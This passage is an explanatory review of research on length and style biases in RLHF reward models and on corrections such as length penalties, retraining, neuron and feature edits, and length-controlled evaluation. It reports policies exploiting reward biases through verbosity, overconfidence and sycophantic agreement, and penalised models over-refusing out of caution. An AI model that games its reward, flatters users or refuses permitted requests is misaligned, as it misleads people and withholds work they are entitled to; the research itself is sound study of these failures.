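This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favours a high stated probability, which is different from a confident tone. The gap between average confidence and accuracy also grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Only 4 of those points came from higher confidence, and the experiment doesn't show why the policy got more questions wrong.

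The result also comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The four runs at λ = 8 varied a lot, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. The researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens during training, so the policy without a length penalty had little room to become long-winded, which is the problem the penalty is meant to solve.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Miao and colleagues, whose work Lamparth and colleagues describe, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty of the same form. GPT-4's preference for the penalised models still declined late in training. The remaining problem was that the models refused too many requests out of caution. The evidence for the refusals was a set of examples, not a measured comparison with unpenalised training.

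A reward that favours brevity could also favour answers that flatter users by taking their side. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which the writer asks who was in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had blamed the writer. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the trivia experiment, though, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy dropped a correct answer when a user questioned it.

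### Why a fixed set of answers can't show this

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, to check that its rewards no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answers. A good result there may not predict what a policy trained on the corrected reward will write, because the policy writes new answers, and which ones it moves towards depends on what the starting model tends to write.

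A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows the difficulty. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and truth with equal weights, and the developer deletes the length term. The policy no longer gets paid for length, so it also loses whatever tended to come with length in the starting model's answers. In their setting, in which the three features follow a bell curve, average confidence changes by

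−(covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's answers) / β

and average truth changes by the same formula with truth in place of confidence. A covariance is positive if two features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

Suppose that one starting model's longer answers hedge more (a covariance of −0.2 with confidence) and are more accurate (+0.2 with truth). With β = 0.5, deleting the length term raises confidence by 0.4 and lowers truth by 0.4. Another starting model's longer answers ramble, so they are less accurate (−0.2) and no more or less confident. Deleting the same term there raises truth by 0.4 and doesn't change confidence. The benchmark score is the same in both cases because the reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same.

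Lamparth and colleagues prove this for every score that a developer could compute from a fixed set of answers, even if the developer knew each answer's true quality. Adding more questions to the benchmark, or more features to check, doesn't help. The proof relies on the benchmark's answers coming from a different source than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(reward/β). That estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

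Benchmarks are still useful for choosing a reward model. Wen and colleagues, cited in the same paper, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and then optimised policies against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the outcome of reinforcement learning. So a higher score usually meant a better policy, but reward models with similar scores sometimes produced quite different policies.

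Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any proposed correction by using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and reporting how the answers change. They recommend measuring correctness along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more starting models from different families. They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving the spread has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy may behave better only because it has changed less from the starting model.

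If quality falls, they suggest applying only part of the correction, at several strengths. If quality improves at a lower strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful along with the bias. Even a good result applies only to the features the developer measured.

They looked for this kind of evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported all of it. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough of the other features. None measured how confident the policies' answers were after a length correction.

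### Retraining the reward model

A penalty per token assumes that each extra token earns the same undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from answer length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A similar curve would explain why newer reward models give slightly higher scores to longer ordinary answers but lower scores to heavily padded ones.

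They then kept training the reward model on people's choices, adding a penalty whenever its scores correlated with the fitted curve. They alternated between training the two networks so that the curve still fit the reward model as it changed.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, correcting the reward model lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% where people had chosen the longer answer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to label training pairs for a policy. Answers averaged 174 tokens with the corrected model, compared with 254 with the uncorrected one, and the policy's length-adjusted win rate against its starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. A plain length penalty gave a win rate of 57.7%, so the way length is corrected seems to matter.

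They interpret the lost accuracy on longer answers as the loss of a shortcut. But some of it may be a real loss because, as they acknowledge, people often prefer a more thorough answer.

Huang and colleagues' method subtracts a fitted length curve from a finished reward model's scores, so the model doesn't need retraining. Lamparth and colleagues retested the method on maths questions. For AllenAI's reward model, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the accuracy of the model's pick from 64 answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy changed by less than a point for the other four reward models. Lamparth and colleagues used the method's default strength, so tuning it for each reward model might have avoided the loss.

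Causal regularisation applies to other features as well as length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group answers by the unwanted feature, for example into short, medium and long, and penalise the reward model during training if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. A second version compares the groups separately for the answers people chose and the answers they rejected. This allows chosen and rejected answers to differ in average length, as long as length makes no further difference to the score.

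They tested the method on flattery by planting a bias in questions where the user suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the start of the rejected answer the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, for 93% of test prompts all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The first version of the correction reduced this to 63% and the second to 20%. The test only measures how often a stock phrase appears, so it doesn't show whether the language model became more willing to contradict a user who is wrong.

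The second version did badly on one of the other tests. The policy was trained on data in which positive film reviews always mentioned a certain topic, such as music, and then had to say whether a review was positive. Among reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the first version and 58% with the second. Neither version was best on every test, so a developer would have to test both.

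*Patterning in Practice* reweights the training data without changing the training method. It estimates how giving more weight to each pair of answers would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard groups. It then chooses weights that should make the model better on Hard, where style favours the worse answer, and worse on Easy, and retrains the model with them. The estimates take extra computation, but weights computed on a model with 9 billion parameters also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion.

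The weights can be traced to individual training pairs. When accuracy collapsed on one kind of safety question, the researchers used this tracing to find a small class of pairs that caused most of the collapse, and they confirmed this by experiment.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and needs the original data or similar data. Several methods instead change the model's internal values while it scores an answer. The simplest remove a single direction from those values, which worked for padding and hedging but much less well for agreement with the user.

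Sun and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's internal states for formatted and plain answers and subtracted it at every layer they edited. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, because the difference also contained information about content. Their own method avoided this large drop by switching off ten formatting features. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an internal state with a small number of active features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the markers for bold text.

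This needs an autoencoder already trained for the same family of models, and features chosen for one reward model don't always work for another. When Sun and colleagues applied features found in one reward model to another from AllenAI's Tulu family, the Tulu model's accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on the Hard group but fell from 92% to 54% on the Easy group.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons, the network's basic units. The researchers find the neurons whose activity best tracks five features (length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt) and hold each neuron at its typical value. They change fewer than 2% of all neurons. The method doesn't need an autoencoder, but it requires a search for how many neurons to hold fixed for each feature.

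The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, that several corrections made to accuracy on RM-Bench. The first three rows come from that study and use FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3.

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | −6.0 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Fitted length curve, subtracted afterwards | −28.8 | +30.3 | −0.1 |
| Fixing neurons | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
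| Switching off autoencoder features (average of six reward models) | −5.1 | +7.3 | +0.5 |
| Reweighting the training data | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |

Most of these corrections raise accuracy on Hard but lower it on Easy. Some of the loss on Easy is harmless, since a reward model can get those pairs right by favouring elaborate answers, and a model that judged only content would do equally well on both groups. But a correction can be too large. Subtracting the fitted curve left FsfairX with 60% on Easy and 80% on Hard, so it had gone from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Reweighting used RM-Bench to choose its weights, so RewardBench 2 is a fairer test of it, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

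Fixing neurons avoided the trade-off on FsfairX mostly by changing very little, and its effect on trained policies was similarly small. The researchers had FsfairX label pairs of answers and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. With no correction, the policy won 49.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 51.2% with the fixed neurons and 46.9% with the length penalty. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 37.8%, 39.5% and 44.0%, which moved the length penalty from last to first. The penalty cut the average answer from 2,368 characters to 1,881, while the neuron edit cut it by only 23 characters. Which correction looks better depends on whether the longer answers won because of their quality or their length.

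A developer may not know in advance which bias matters, so *BiasReducer* prepares a separate edit for each of several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Each edit changes only the final weighted sum of internal values. For each feature, the method picks the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a set limit. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly the rewards depend on them and applies the edits for the top few. This requires no labels showing which answers are better.

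Across five reward models, the edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard group from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for a method that retrains the model. On a set of Arena votes in which style favored the losing answer, accuracy rose by 18 points. Both tests contain only cases where preferring style is a mistake, so they don't measure how much accuracy the edits lose when the more elaborate answer is better.

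The researchers also came closer than most to following Lamparth and colleagues' advice. They used an edited reward model for both best-of-n sampling and GRPO training, on two policies, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. The answers became less verbose and less sycophantic, and their quality stayed about the same. They didn't ask Claude to judge confidence, the feature that changed in the trivia experiment.

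### Adjusting the evaluation or the prompt

Length-controlled evaluation corrects for length when comparing trained policies, without changing the reward. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test, has a language model judge each policy's answers against another model's, fits a regression with a term for length, and predicts the win rate with that term removed. Arena's style control applies a similar correction to people's votes. Length-controlled evaluation is inexpensive and requires no access to the reward model.

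*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* warned that it was unclear whether policies could learn to exploit the adjusted score too. The adjustment also corrects only for length. If the judge likes confident answers, a policy whose answers became shorter and more overconfident could gain on the adjusted score, and the score wouldn't reveal the change.

The same paper argues that many prompts don't make clear how long the answer should be. A request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore put a word limit in the prompt and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo broke such limits almost half the time.

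The researchers then built training pairs from existing human choices. When people had preferred the longer answer, they made two copies of the pair. One had a length limit that both answers met, and it kept the original preference. The other had a limit between the two lengths, so the shorter answer won. A policy trained on both kinds of pair and the original data exceeded the limits less often and won more comparisons than policies trained in the ordinary way. The method doesn't require estimating how much people like length, but it helps only when the user or developer can say how long the answer should be.
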